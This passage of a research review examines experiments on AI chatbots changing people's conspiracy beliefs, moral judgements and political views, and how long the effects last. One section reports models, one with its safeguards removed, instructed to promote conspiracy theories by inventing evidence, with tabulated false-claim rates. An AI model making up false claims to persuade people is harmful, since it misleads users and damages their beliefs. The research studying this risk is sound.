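These effects are probably smaller than the one in 2024, though the models and participants also differed. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model argued less from evidence and more often urged people to wait for it. The conversations made participants less confident that there had been a plot, but didn't increase their trust in the official explanation. That trust did increase in the Kirk experiment, where investigators had released more information.

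The researchers then checked whether the conversations made people more sceptical of conspiracy theories about future events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had had the first debunking conversation had roughly half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But the Kirk follow-up, which was larger and planned in advance, found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan. General conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. It is therefore doubtful that the effect carries over to future events.

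### Arguing for the conspiracy

In all of these experiments, the model argued for the side with better evidence. A 2024 finding had already hinted that this mattered. When participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments on unwitting people, the model failed to talk them out of it and sometimes strengthened their belief. Rand concluded that the model was "essentially following facts". This could be because people can tell good arguments from bad ones, or because GPT-4 Turbo did not make up bad ones. To separate these explanations, researchers needed a model that would make false claims.

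Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 American participants. They report the results in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a preprint first titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, and they allowed it to invent evidence in all but the third experiment. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

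The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which researchers had removed the safeguards. The second used the standard version, the third used the same standard version with an instruction to use only accurate claims, and the fourth compared newer models from four companies.

| Model | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
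|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief in a conspiracy theory when told to argue for it about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. Removing the safeguards made little difference, because standard GPT-4o also argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger than those of the AI that argued against it, and their trust in AI rose slightly more.

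The two effects may be slightly less equal than they look. There was no control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change without persuasion. Random assignment therefore shows that the conversations caused the gap of about 26 points between the two groups, but not how much of it came from belief rising in one group and how much from belief falling in the other. If everyone's belief would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the first experiment's effects would be 15.6 points for the theory and 10.1 against it.

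### Allowing only accurate claims

When the researchers told GPT-4o to argue only with accurate claims, it remained about as good at debunking conspiracy theories but became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting them. This was partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where it was assigned to promote a theory, it did not argue for it and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as standard GPT-4o's.

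So a model can still mislead with mostly true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which limits what a rule about individual claims can achieve.

The researchers recruited each group separately, so the comparison with the earlier experiments is not randomized. The third group was also about 11 years younger on average than the first two. But age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, and debunking worked about equally well in all three groups, so the instruction is the most likely cause of the drop.

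GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the final experiment, behaved similarly without being told to. Asked to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models shown in the table were of the same generation and mostly complied, so capable models do not always refuse.

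### Undoing the change

For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory also received a correction. Participants first read that the AI might have used false information. They then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o, which was given the whole earlier conversation and rebutted the false claims in it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant thought the government might be spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. This participant's belief rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

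In the last experiment, the people who had heard the case against the theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed down. This is some evidence that accurate persuasion holds up better under scrutiny. But the conditions were unusually favourable to correction. It came within minutes, from a model with access to exactly what the first one had claimed. People had also just read that they had probably been deceived, which made it obvious what answer the researchers hoped for. And because the correction was immediate, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

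### Truth, or whichever side the model is given?

On average, the conversations move people towards whichever side the model argues for, provided that the model will make false claims. People in these experiments seem to have been poor at spotting such claims during a conversation. Truth has an advantage when the model is restricted to accurate claims, because it then has fewer arguments for a false theory. This also explains the MK-Ultra result.

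Costello, Pelrine and colleagues point to large changes in belief as a further sign of an advantage for truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Part of this difference may come from the 0-to-100 scale. A participant has to start at 60 or below to rise by 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall by as much. Because the average starting point was 55, more people probably had room for a large fall.

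In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who said they would probably publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, that share rose by about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible. However, the experiment measured only what participants said they would do, not whether they published anything.

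The two papers also studied different people. The 2024 participants already believed their theory, while those in 2026 were undecided and had chosen a theory they found at least partly credible. Raising someone's belief from 55 to 69 is probably easier than convincing a person who starts at 5, and the 2026 experiments included no one who started that low. Firm sceptics may still be open to persuasion, since in the policy experiments the people who disagreed with the AI moved the furthest.

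## Do conversations with an AI change moral judgements?

The evidence on moral judgements is much thinner than the evidence on politics. The political experiments in *Science* had tens of thousands of participants and covered hundreds of issues, whereas the moral experiments described here each had between about 50 and 1,300 participants and covered at most 20 dilemmas. In several of them, participants read advice that a model had written earlier instead of discussing the dilemma with it. Only two of these experiments followed up with participants, both after two weeks, with a combined 171 people in the last survey.

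Answers to moral questions also cannot be fact-checked the way claims about conspiracy theories can. A fact-checker can work out whether a chatbot told the truth about jet fuel, but not whether it gave the right answer about sacrificing one person to save five. Researchers therefore cannot easily say whether a change of mind was an improvement, but they can study how it came about, particularly whether people weighed the arguments or just took the advice.

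### Advice about a runaway tram

Early researchers used the trolley problem. In the "bridge" version, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible will approve of pushing him, while someone who thinks it wrong to use a person as a mere means will disapprove.

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, changing only the wording. The answers, collected in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, were sometimes yes and sometimes no. Participants who read one of these answers tended to follow it, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them. The inconsistency is now mostly of historical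 interest, since later versions of ChatGPT recognized the dilemma and did not take a side.

The same team then tested whether ChatGPT's advice needed arguments to influence people's judgements. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) showed 1,269 people advice for or against pushing the stranger. They removed the argument from half of the answers, leaving only the recommendation, and attributed half of them to an unnamed "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT.

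| Source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice had a large effect, but neither the argument nor the source made a statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find such dilemmas distressing and welcome any advice that gets them out of one. That is plausible, though a recommendation without an argument might also prompt people to think of the argument themselves.

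The gap of more than 40 percentage points probably overstates the influence of a typical piece of advice. Everyone in the experiment received one of two opposite recommendations, so the gap combines the effects of both. The researchers also analysed only participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was, which left out people who had paid it little attention.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found, in two studies with 1,925 participants, that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but that it did not affect some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

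### Do people weigh the reasons?

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others, which people are more likely to face than a decision about whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns they could get $300 online. Participants in the United Kingdom marked what the person should do on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

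In the first of three experiments, 189 people read advice from GPT-4o on six such dilemmas. Those who read selfish advice ended up about 13 points closer to the selfish option than those who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to a philosopher with a PhD instead of GPT-4o made no detectable difference, although participants considered the philosopher more reliable.

The second experiment tested whether a chatbot has less influence on people's moral judgements after giving them bad advice. The 490 participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about problems of their own choosing. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. One person asked how to deal with teammates who weren't pulling their weight, and AdviceAI recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated this version far lower, but when it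 later gave sensible advice about a moral dilemma, it influenced them about as much as the competent version did.

This could mean that people judge each argument on its merits, whatever its source. The third experiment tested this by giving all 663 participants the same selfish recommendation but varying the text that came with it. One group read reasonable arguments for the recommendation. A second group read a neutral summary of the dilemma, included to keep the text equally long. A third group read absurd arguments, such as that laptops can become sentient and might resent a low price.

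The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option. The absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way. Adding reasonable arguments to the recommendation made no statistically significant difference. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI as long as its advice "seems good enough" and contains nothing obviously wrong.

The evidence that people ignore good reasons is weaker than this sounds. The group given reasonable arguments and the group given none moved 8.4 points on average, so the first group must have moved about 10 points, 3 more than the second. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which here is around 9 points. They could easily have missed a real difference of 3 points, which would mean that reasons increased the effect by more than 40%. The experiment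 does show that people will move some way without being offered a reason.

Landes and colleagues did not follow up with participants, and they suspect that the effects may be short-lived. Someone who has only accepted a recommendation has no argument to recall when they face the question again.

### Arguing against a person's own answer

All these participants received advice that might or might not match their own view. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested only arguments against the participant's view. Its participants, 56 Japanese adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, judged the bridge dilemma and a version in which pulling a switch diverts the tram towards one person. An experimenter then reminded each participant of their answer and played a recording of ChatGPT producing arguments against it. The participant read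 these aloud and judged the dilemma again.

In the switch dilemma, 32% of participants reversed their judgement, and in the bridge dilemma 37% did. A reversal could be small, because the six-point scale had no midpoint and a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted. Every participant saw a counterargument, so there is no way to tell how many would have switched if they had simply been asked twice. Participants may also have felt some pressure to reconsider, because an experimenter reminded them of their answer and then had them read the counterargument aloud.

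The age difference is uncertain. In the switch dilemma, 39% of the older adults reversed their judgement, compared with 23% of the younger ones. In the bridge dilemma, 41% and 32% did. Across both dilemmas, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), although the older adults moved significantly further along the scale in the switch dilemma. Older adults with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to reverse their judgement, but only in the bridge dilemma. Only 9 of the 74 older adults had ever used a language model, compared with 47 of the 56 younger ones, so the difference could be due to the novelty of the technology rather than to age.

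People who found the question difficult were more likely to change their minds, but trust in AI did not predict who would. This fits the suggestion that people take moral advice partly to avoid making a hard choice.

The study also helps to interpret the earlier bridge experiment. Before they saw any counterargument, 27% of Tamura and colleagues' participants approved of pushing the stranger, close to the 18% to 27% who approved in the earlier experiment after advice not to push him. If the two groups started from similar views, the advice in the earlier experiment changed judgements mainly when it favoured pushing him.

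### Two models with different principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's general approach to moral questions. They created two versions of GPT-4o. The duty version argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong regardless of the good they would do. The consequences version argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

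In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two versions. Participants discussed each dilemma with that version, typically for two or three exchanges, and then gave their verdict. Two weeks after that, they again judged the same 20 dilemmas on their own.

Lyu and colleagues measured the change using process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. It is meant to separate two reasons for accepting harm. Someone who approves of torturing a prisoner to find a bomb may care a great deal about the people the bomb would kill, or may not mind torture very much. To tell these apart, researchers also ask about cases in which the harm achieves little, such as torturing a prisoner to find a stolen bicycle. Ten of the 20 dilemmas involved a harm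 that was justified by its consequences, and the other ten involved a similar harm that was not.

The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability *U*. When consequences do not decide the matter, the person rejects the harm on principle with probability *D*, and otherwise accepts it. Such a person rejects a pointless harm if either consideration applies, but rejects a worthwhile harm only on principle. If *R* is the share of harms that the person rejects, then

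$$U = R_{\text{pointless}} - R_{\text{worthwhile}} \qquad\qquad D = \frac{R_{\text{worthwhile}}}{1 - U}$$

Here are two invented people who give the same answers about worthwhile harms:

| | Pointless harms rejected | Worthwhile harms rejected | *U* (consequences) | *D* (duty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.56 |

Counting only the worthwhile harms they accept would rate Anna and Ben as equally utilitarian. Process dissociation distinguishes them because Anna accepts harm only when the benefits outweigh it, whereas Ben accepts it nearly as often when they don't. For a perfect utilitarian, *U* is 1 and the formula for *D* gives zero divided by zero, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one such participant from the first study and four from the second.

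Each version of the model moved people towards its own principle. The table shows average scores in units of roughly one standard deviation and gives the difference between the two groups as Cohen's d.

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty score** | | | |
| Talked with the duty version | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Talked with the consequences version | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
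| Difference (d) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| **Consequences score** | | | |
| Talked with the duty version | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Talked with the consequences version | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Difference (d) | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

After two weeks, the gap in average scores had shrunk from 0.90 to 0.52 on duty (about 58% remained) and from 0.94 to 0.77 on consequences (about 82% remained). The abstract's phrase "only slight decay" is fair for consequences but understates the decline on duty.

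The paper also claims, without good evidence, that the two kinds of change last differently. The duty score fell by 0.23 in the two weeks after the duty conversations, and the consequences score fell by 0.16 after the others. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but with about 60 people in each group, the difference between the two falls is no reason to think that one kind of change fades faster.

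The researchers assigned participants in the first study at random, so the difference between the groups two weeks later is good evidence that the conversations had a lasting effect on the answers. But the study had no group without an AI, so it does not show how far each version moved people from the answers they would otherwise have given. The second study, with 274 Americans, had a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, the duty version raised duty scores by d = 0.77 and the consequences version raised consequences scores by d = 0.67. The duty version also lowered consequences scores by d = 0.75, which it had not clearly done in the first study. The researchers did not follow up with these participants, so nobody has measured a lasting effect against a control group.

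These effects look much larger than the political ones. A d of 0.77 would be about 21 points out of 100 if the standard deviation were about 27 points, as in one political study. But the moral effects come from 20 discussions instead of one, and the immediate scores are based on what people said about each dilemma just after a model had argued about it.

### When the first rating decides the direction

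The other experiment with a follow-up, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), used short conversations about ordinary misconduct. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, participants spent five minutes with a chatbot. For four of the acts, it discussed the act and tried to change the rating, and for the other four it chatted about a neutral subject such as cats and dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight once more 14 to 16 days later.

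The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one or the other at random if it was exactly 5. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up, but this happened with only 26 of the 47 people. The control average changed little, from 5.6 to 5.5 and then 5.4.

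This design is vulnerable to regression to the mean. High and low first ratings both tend to drift towards the middle when people rate again, which is also the direction the chatbot was meant to move them.

The control average does not reveal this drift because it mixes high and low ratings. Suppose someone rates two control acts at 8 and 3, and two weeks later at 7 and 4. The average is 5.5 both times. If the chatbot had discussed those two acts, the same changes would have counted as two successes, one for leniency and one for strictness. The researchers' overall "persuasion index" has the same problem. It counts movement in the chatbot's intended direction as positive for the discussed acts, but always counts a rise as positive for the control acts, so rises and falls in the control ratings partly cancel out.

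Teng and colleagues checked for this in their supplement by comparing the discussed acts with control acts whose ratings had started on the same side of 5. The immediate effect seems to be real, because right after the conversation, ratings of the discussed acts had moved significantly more than those of the control acts in both directions, although the result for leniency was only just significant (p = 0.045).

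The check is less reassuring about the following two weeks. Ratings of the control acts that had started above 5 fell significantly (p = 0.005), as regression to the mean predicts, while ratings of the acts discussed with the lenient chatbot stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the difference between the two sets of acts shrank. Measuring how much of the effect remained would require comparing the change from the first rating to the follow-up in both sets, which the paper does not report.

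The abstract's claim that the effects grew stronger over two weeks is poorly supported. It rests on larger values of Cohen's d at the follow-up, but the follow-up ratings did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation. The largest of these values is also given as 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the text. The researchers could have avoided the problem by assigning the chatbot's direction at random, regardless of the first rating.

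### New verdicts or new principles?

A person can change their judgement about a dilemma without changing any of their principles. They may have noticed a feature of the case that they had overlooked, or simply accepted the chatbot's judgement. A changed principle should also affect their judgements about cases the conversation didn't cover.

Process dissociation does not show which of these happened in Lyu and colleagues' first study, because the scores summarize verdicts on 20 dilemmas and participants had discussed every one of them. Someone who took the duty version's advice each time would get a high duty score without having adopted any general view. They would get a high score again two weeks later if they remembered their verdicts or wanted to be consistent with them. The researchers argue that two weeks is long enough to limit the effect of memory and that the lasting change shows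 "internalization". A follow-up with 20 new dilemmas would have been a much better test of internalization.

In the second study, after the dilemmas, participants also rated 11 proposed policies that the model had not discussed, including legal abortion, a ban on private gun ownership, compulsory military service and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the duty version raised people's duty scores, which in turn reduced their agreement with ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The reductions were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a 7-point scale. The consequences version had no significant effect of this kind. The researchers' explanation is that people who focus on duties are wary of endorsing any new policy that might violate one, and so prefer to leave things as they are.

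These figures come from mediation analysis, which multiplies two estimates. One is how much the duty version raised duty scores, which random assignment supports. The other is how much less people with higher duty scores liked each policy, which is only a correlation. Religious participants, for example, might both reject harm in the dilemmas and oppose abortion, without one causing the other. The product, called an indirect effect, can be statistically significant even if people who talked with the duty version and people in the control group rated the policy equally on average. Comparing those average ratings directly would be more convincing, because random assignment would support the whole comparison.

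Teng and colleagues also asked how severely the person in each scenario deserved punishment, which the chatbot had not been told to change. People who had come to see an act as less immoral did not want significantly less punishment for it, either right away or two weeks later. The conversations may have changed one answer without changing much else. But the researchers point out that punishment is a separate kind of judgement, and with so few participants a modest effect could have gone undetected.

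Landes and colleagues mention eating meat as a case where the difference matters. They write that it seems odd to believe eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so. An experiment could have a model argue about meat and ask participants weeks later about leather, zoos and medical tests on mice. Participants who had taken on a principle about animal suffering should answer at least some of these questions differently and be able to say why, while those who had only deferred to the model would have no particular reason to change their answers.

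## How much of the change remains after weeks or months?

The two follow-ups on moral attitudes came after only two weeks. Those on political opinions and conspiracy beliefs came later, in one case after about ten months. The table gives effects in points on the 0–100 scale, except for the conspiracy experiment, where the effect is a percentage of the starting rating.

| Experiment | Interval | People re-surveyed | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention share |
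|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on ten British policies | 1 month | Thousands | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| GPT-4o on a wider set of policies | 1 month | Thousands | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| AI for Trump against AI for Harris | Over 1 month | 1,936 | About 3 | About 0.8 (not significant) | 26% or 34%, depending on the method |
| GPT-4 Turbo on conspiracy theories | 2 months | – | 21% fall (control 1%) | Still lower | – |
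| Newer models on ten British policies | 5–10 months | 2,782 in total | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human persuaders on the same policies | 5–10 months | (same survey) | 7.3 | 0.4 (not significant) | 5% |

### After one month

In their *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed people who had talked with GPT-4o in one of two rounds, the first covering ten policies and the second hundreds. In the first round, 36% of the initial attitude change remained, and in the second, 42%. Counting only the uncertainty in the later effects, the share could be anywhere from about 24% to 48% in the first round and from 32% to 51% in the second. The two rounds gave similar results, so the finding probably doesn't depend on a few unusual issues.

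Some participants in the first round read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of chatting with it. According to the paper's supplement, the message moved opinions by 6.1 points at first, and about half of that effect (3.0 points) remained a month later. The conversation's effect was 2.9 points larger than the message's at first, but only 0.1 points larger after a month.

Some of that narrowing is to be expected. If both effects had shrunk to 40% of their original size, the conversation's lead would have fallen from 2.9 points to about 1.2. The estimated remaining lead of 0.1 points also has a margin of error of roughly 2 points either way, so the conversation may still have been somewhat ahead. But these results are not good evidence that a nine-minute conversation changes opinions more durably than a minute of reading. That matters to a campaign because getting people to read a paragraph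 is far easier than getting them to discuss politics with a chatbot.

### Where the "third" in the election study comes from

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month after the conversations about Harris and Trump, and 84% of the 2,306 responded. The researchers concluded that slightly more than a third of the original effects persisted, but their calculation differs from the one used for the British retention shares.

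The direct method compares people randomly assigned to the pro-Trump AI with people randomly assigned to the pro-Harris AI. At the follow-up, the difference in candidate preference between the two groups was 26% of its original size. It had fallen from about 3 points to less than 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of fewer than 2,000 people.

The researchers had planned a more sensitive analysis. For each person, they calculated how far the rating had moved right after the conversation and how far it had moved by the follow-up, both measured from the first rating. They then used the immediate change to predict the later one, adjusting for where the person had started:

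$$(\text{follow-up} - \text{before}) = b_0 + b_1 \times (\text{right after} - \text{before}) + b_2 \times \text{before}$$

For candidate preference, people who had moved 10 points further than others right after the conversation were on average still 3.4 points further along at the follow-up ($b_1 = 0.34$, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44).

The weakness of this method is that it counts every immediate change as an effect of the conversation. Suppose a woman whose view of the candidates is about 60 carelessly marks 50 on the first survey, then marks 60 after the conversation and again a month later. The formula counts her as having a lasting change of mind, although the AI did not change her view. Lin and colleagues ran simulations in which the method recovered the true retention share on average, but their simulated people gave the first two ratings without error, so this problem could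 not arise. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but argue that other influences are unlikely to have caused the immediate changes because only about eight minutes of conversation separated the first two ratings. This argument addresses outside events better than it addresses careless ratings.

The vote choice results show how noisy the direct comparison is. Right after the conversation, the share who would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher with the pro-Harris AI than with the pro-Trump AI. At the follow-up, the difference was 3.0 points. The corresponding effect on voting for Trump fell from 2.2 points to 0.04. It is hard to see why one effect would last and the other vanish, and both follow-up estimates have a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

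A reasonable guess for the election study is therefore that a quarter to a third of the initial effect remained, not far below the British result. But the direct evidence that any of it lasted is much weaker, mainly because the initial effect was so small.

### After five to ten months

The longest follow-up comes from the Oxford and AI Security Institute experiments that compared AI with debaters, canvassers and other human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone the AI or the humans had tried to persuade, and the control group, to answer the same questions again. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people did so, about 69% of the original participants. They typically answered ten months after the conversation in the first two experiments and five months after it in the third.

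The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over the humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4).

The effect of human persuasion may have lasted as well as the AI's but been too small to detect. If the humans had retained the same 14% as the AI, their remaining effect would have been about 1 point, well within the margin of error.

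The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, so they had not publicly committed to an analysis before collecting the data. Without that commitment, researchers can try several analyses and report the most striking one. The risk seems modest here because the team invited all the participants and reused the statistical models preregistered for the original experiments, replacing the immediate ratings with the later ones. Return rates also did not differ between people who had talked with the AI and people who had talked with a human. But the confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect comes close to zero, so a preregistered repeat would be valuable.

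The study's design may have made the remaining effect look smaller than it was. Participants averaged about four conversations, and some discussed the same issue in more than one experiment. Someone who was a control on an issue in the autumn may have heard an AI argue about it in the spring, which could have moved the control group's September answers closer to those of the persuaded group.

### How fast does the effect fade?

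Suppose that 40% of the effect survived each month, as the one-month results might suggest. An effect that starts at 12.9 points would then shrink to

$$12.9 \times 0.4^{10} \approx 0.001 \text{ points}$$

after ten months. Even people who answered after five months would retain only $12.9 \times 0.4^{5} \approx 0.13$ points. The follow-up found 1.9 points, and the bottom of its confidence interval, 0.4, is still three times the five-month figure. So the effect almost certainly did not keep shrinking at that rate.

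A curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens out fits both results, whereas a slower constant rate would fit only the later one. If about 83% of the effect survived each month, 2 points would be left after ten months, but nearly 11 points would be left after one. That is a loss of about 17% in the first month, compared with about 60% in the *Science* experiments.

| Assumption | After 1 month | After 5 months | After 10 months |
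|---|---|---|---|
| 40% survives each month | 5.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 83% survives each month | 10.7 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 40% survives the first month, then 90% each month | 5.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The steep early drop is inferred from two different sets of experiments. Both recruited British adults through Prolific and averaged three questions on a 0–100 scale, which makes their results easier to compare. But the one-month figures come from conversations of about nine minutes with a 2024 version of GPT-4o that used a variety of strategies. The later figures come from conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes with newer models, all told to rely on facts. The issues were also chosen differently. People may forget a longer and more factual conversation more slowly. But for the change to fade at a constant rate, the share surviving the first month would have to be about twice as high in the newer experiments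 as in the older ones. That is possible, since nobody re-surveyed the newer participants after one month, but a steep early drop seems more likely.

The data also don't show that the last 1.9 points are permanent. If the effect keeps shrinking by a tenth each month, as in the bottom row of the table, it would be about 0.7 points after 20 months, compared with about 2 points if the remainder were permanent. Another follow-up of the same size would probably be too imprecise to distinguish between these two outcomes, since its margin of error would be 1.5 points.

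Some of the early loss may come from temporary influences wearing off rather than from people changing their minds back. Right after a conversation about rent control, the AI's arguments are the first thing that comes to mind, and a participant may feel some pressure to show that they listened. Both influences are probably much weaker a month later. If so, the immediate effect overstates how much participants were really persuaded, and the retention share understates how much of that persuasion lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. This is fair for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that were lost.

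Debriefing participants may also make persuasion fade faster in the experiments than it would after a conversation with, say, a campaign's chatbot, which would be unlikely to end with a debriefing. Participants in the *Science* experiments received one at the end of the session. In their debriefing, Lin and colleagues told people that the model had been instructed to persuade them and that its messages were not impartial advice, and pointed them to more reliable sources. Anyone who read this before the follow-up had a reason to discount what the AI had told them.

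### Why might conspiracy beliefs hold better?

The 2024 conspiracy experiment seems to have had a more durable effect than the experiments on policy. Participants' belief in the theory they had discussed was still lower after two months, and the paper's title calls the reduction durable. None of these experiments separates the several possible reasons for the difference.

GPT-4 Turbo answered the evidence that each believer had given. If someone believes in a plot because jet fuel can't melt steel, and then learns that steel doesn't need to melt for a building to collapse, the old reason no longer supports the belief when it comes to mind. An argument for rent control rarely removes a reason in this way. It adds one consideration to others, such as a grandmother's rent or a landlord's repair bills, which may outweigh it by next month. This explanation fits the task well, but the one-month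 British data don't support it. The 200-word message did not respond to anyone's reasons, yet its effect lasted at least as well as the conversation's.

Another possible explanation is that people hear more counter-messages about politics than about conspiracy theories. Someone who has warmed to Harris will see advertisements against her every day during a campaign, while someone who has stopped believing in a UFO landing may never hear the case for it again unless they return to a forum about it. Lin and colleagues checked whether the effects faded faster among people who paid more attention to election news. For candidate preference, they estimated that the retained share was roughly 30 percentage points lower among the most attentive people than among the least attentive, but the estimate was also compatible with no difference. Among Harris supporters, the effect on intention to vote persisted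 slightly better in people who paid more attention. The explanation is still plausible, but there is no clear evidence for it.

The questions also differed. Conspiracy participants rated a summary of their own theory, which was a specific claim about what happened. They may have found it easier to remember what they had concluded about that claim than how they had answered three questions on an issue such as taxation. If so, the change would look more lasting even if the underlying belief had partly returned to its original level.

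Finally, the people who returned may have been the ones who stayed persuaded. To test how much this could matter, Lin and colleagues borrowed a check from the conspiracy experiment and assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back completely to their original view. In the election study, this lowered the estimated share of the change that remained from about a third to a quarter. Selective return is therefore unlikely to explain a large difference in how much of the change remains for conspiracy beliefs and policy opinions, unless many more people dropped out of one study than the other.

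In a better test, the same model would talk with the same people about a conspiracy theory and a policy, in random order, and researchers would ask about both two months later. If the change in conspiracy belief was still more durable than the change in policy views, differences between participants or models could not explain why.

### Do carefully considered arguments last longer?

According to the elaboration likelihood model, a long-standing theory in psychology, people can change their minds either by thinking an argument through and connecting it with what they already know, or by relying on a shortcut, such as how confident the speaker sounds or how many arguments there are. Attitudes that people have thought through should last longer, because they can reconstruct the reasons later.

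Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this theory seems to predict that AI persuasion will fade quickly. Their AI sent nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, which gave people less chance to examine each claim and think of objections. The human persuaders' messages were much shorter and slower. Yet 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect, which is the opposite of the prediction.

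This is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears. The margins of error are also consistent with the human messages having kept a slightly larger share of their initial effect than the AI's, say 20% against 17%. People also may not have thought harder about the human messages, since they could have spent the extra waiting time looking at their phones.

The conversation retained 36% of its initial effect and the paragraph 50%, though the uncertainty is again large enough that the true shares could be equal. This comparison shows no sign that careful thought makes persuasion last. If it did, the conversation should have retained a larger share, because participants who have to respond, raise objections and read the answers would be expected to think more than people who only read a paragraph.

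If the theory is right, more of the attitude change should also persist in people who remember the arguments. At the follow-up, Lin and colleagues asked participants what they recalled of the conversation. The retention coefficient for candidate preference was 0.17 higher among those who recalled something than among those who recalled nothing. That difference would be substantial, but it was not statistically significant. People who remember a political conversation for a month may also differ in other ways, such as how much they care about politics.

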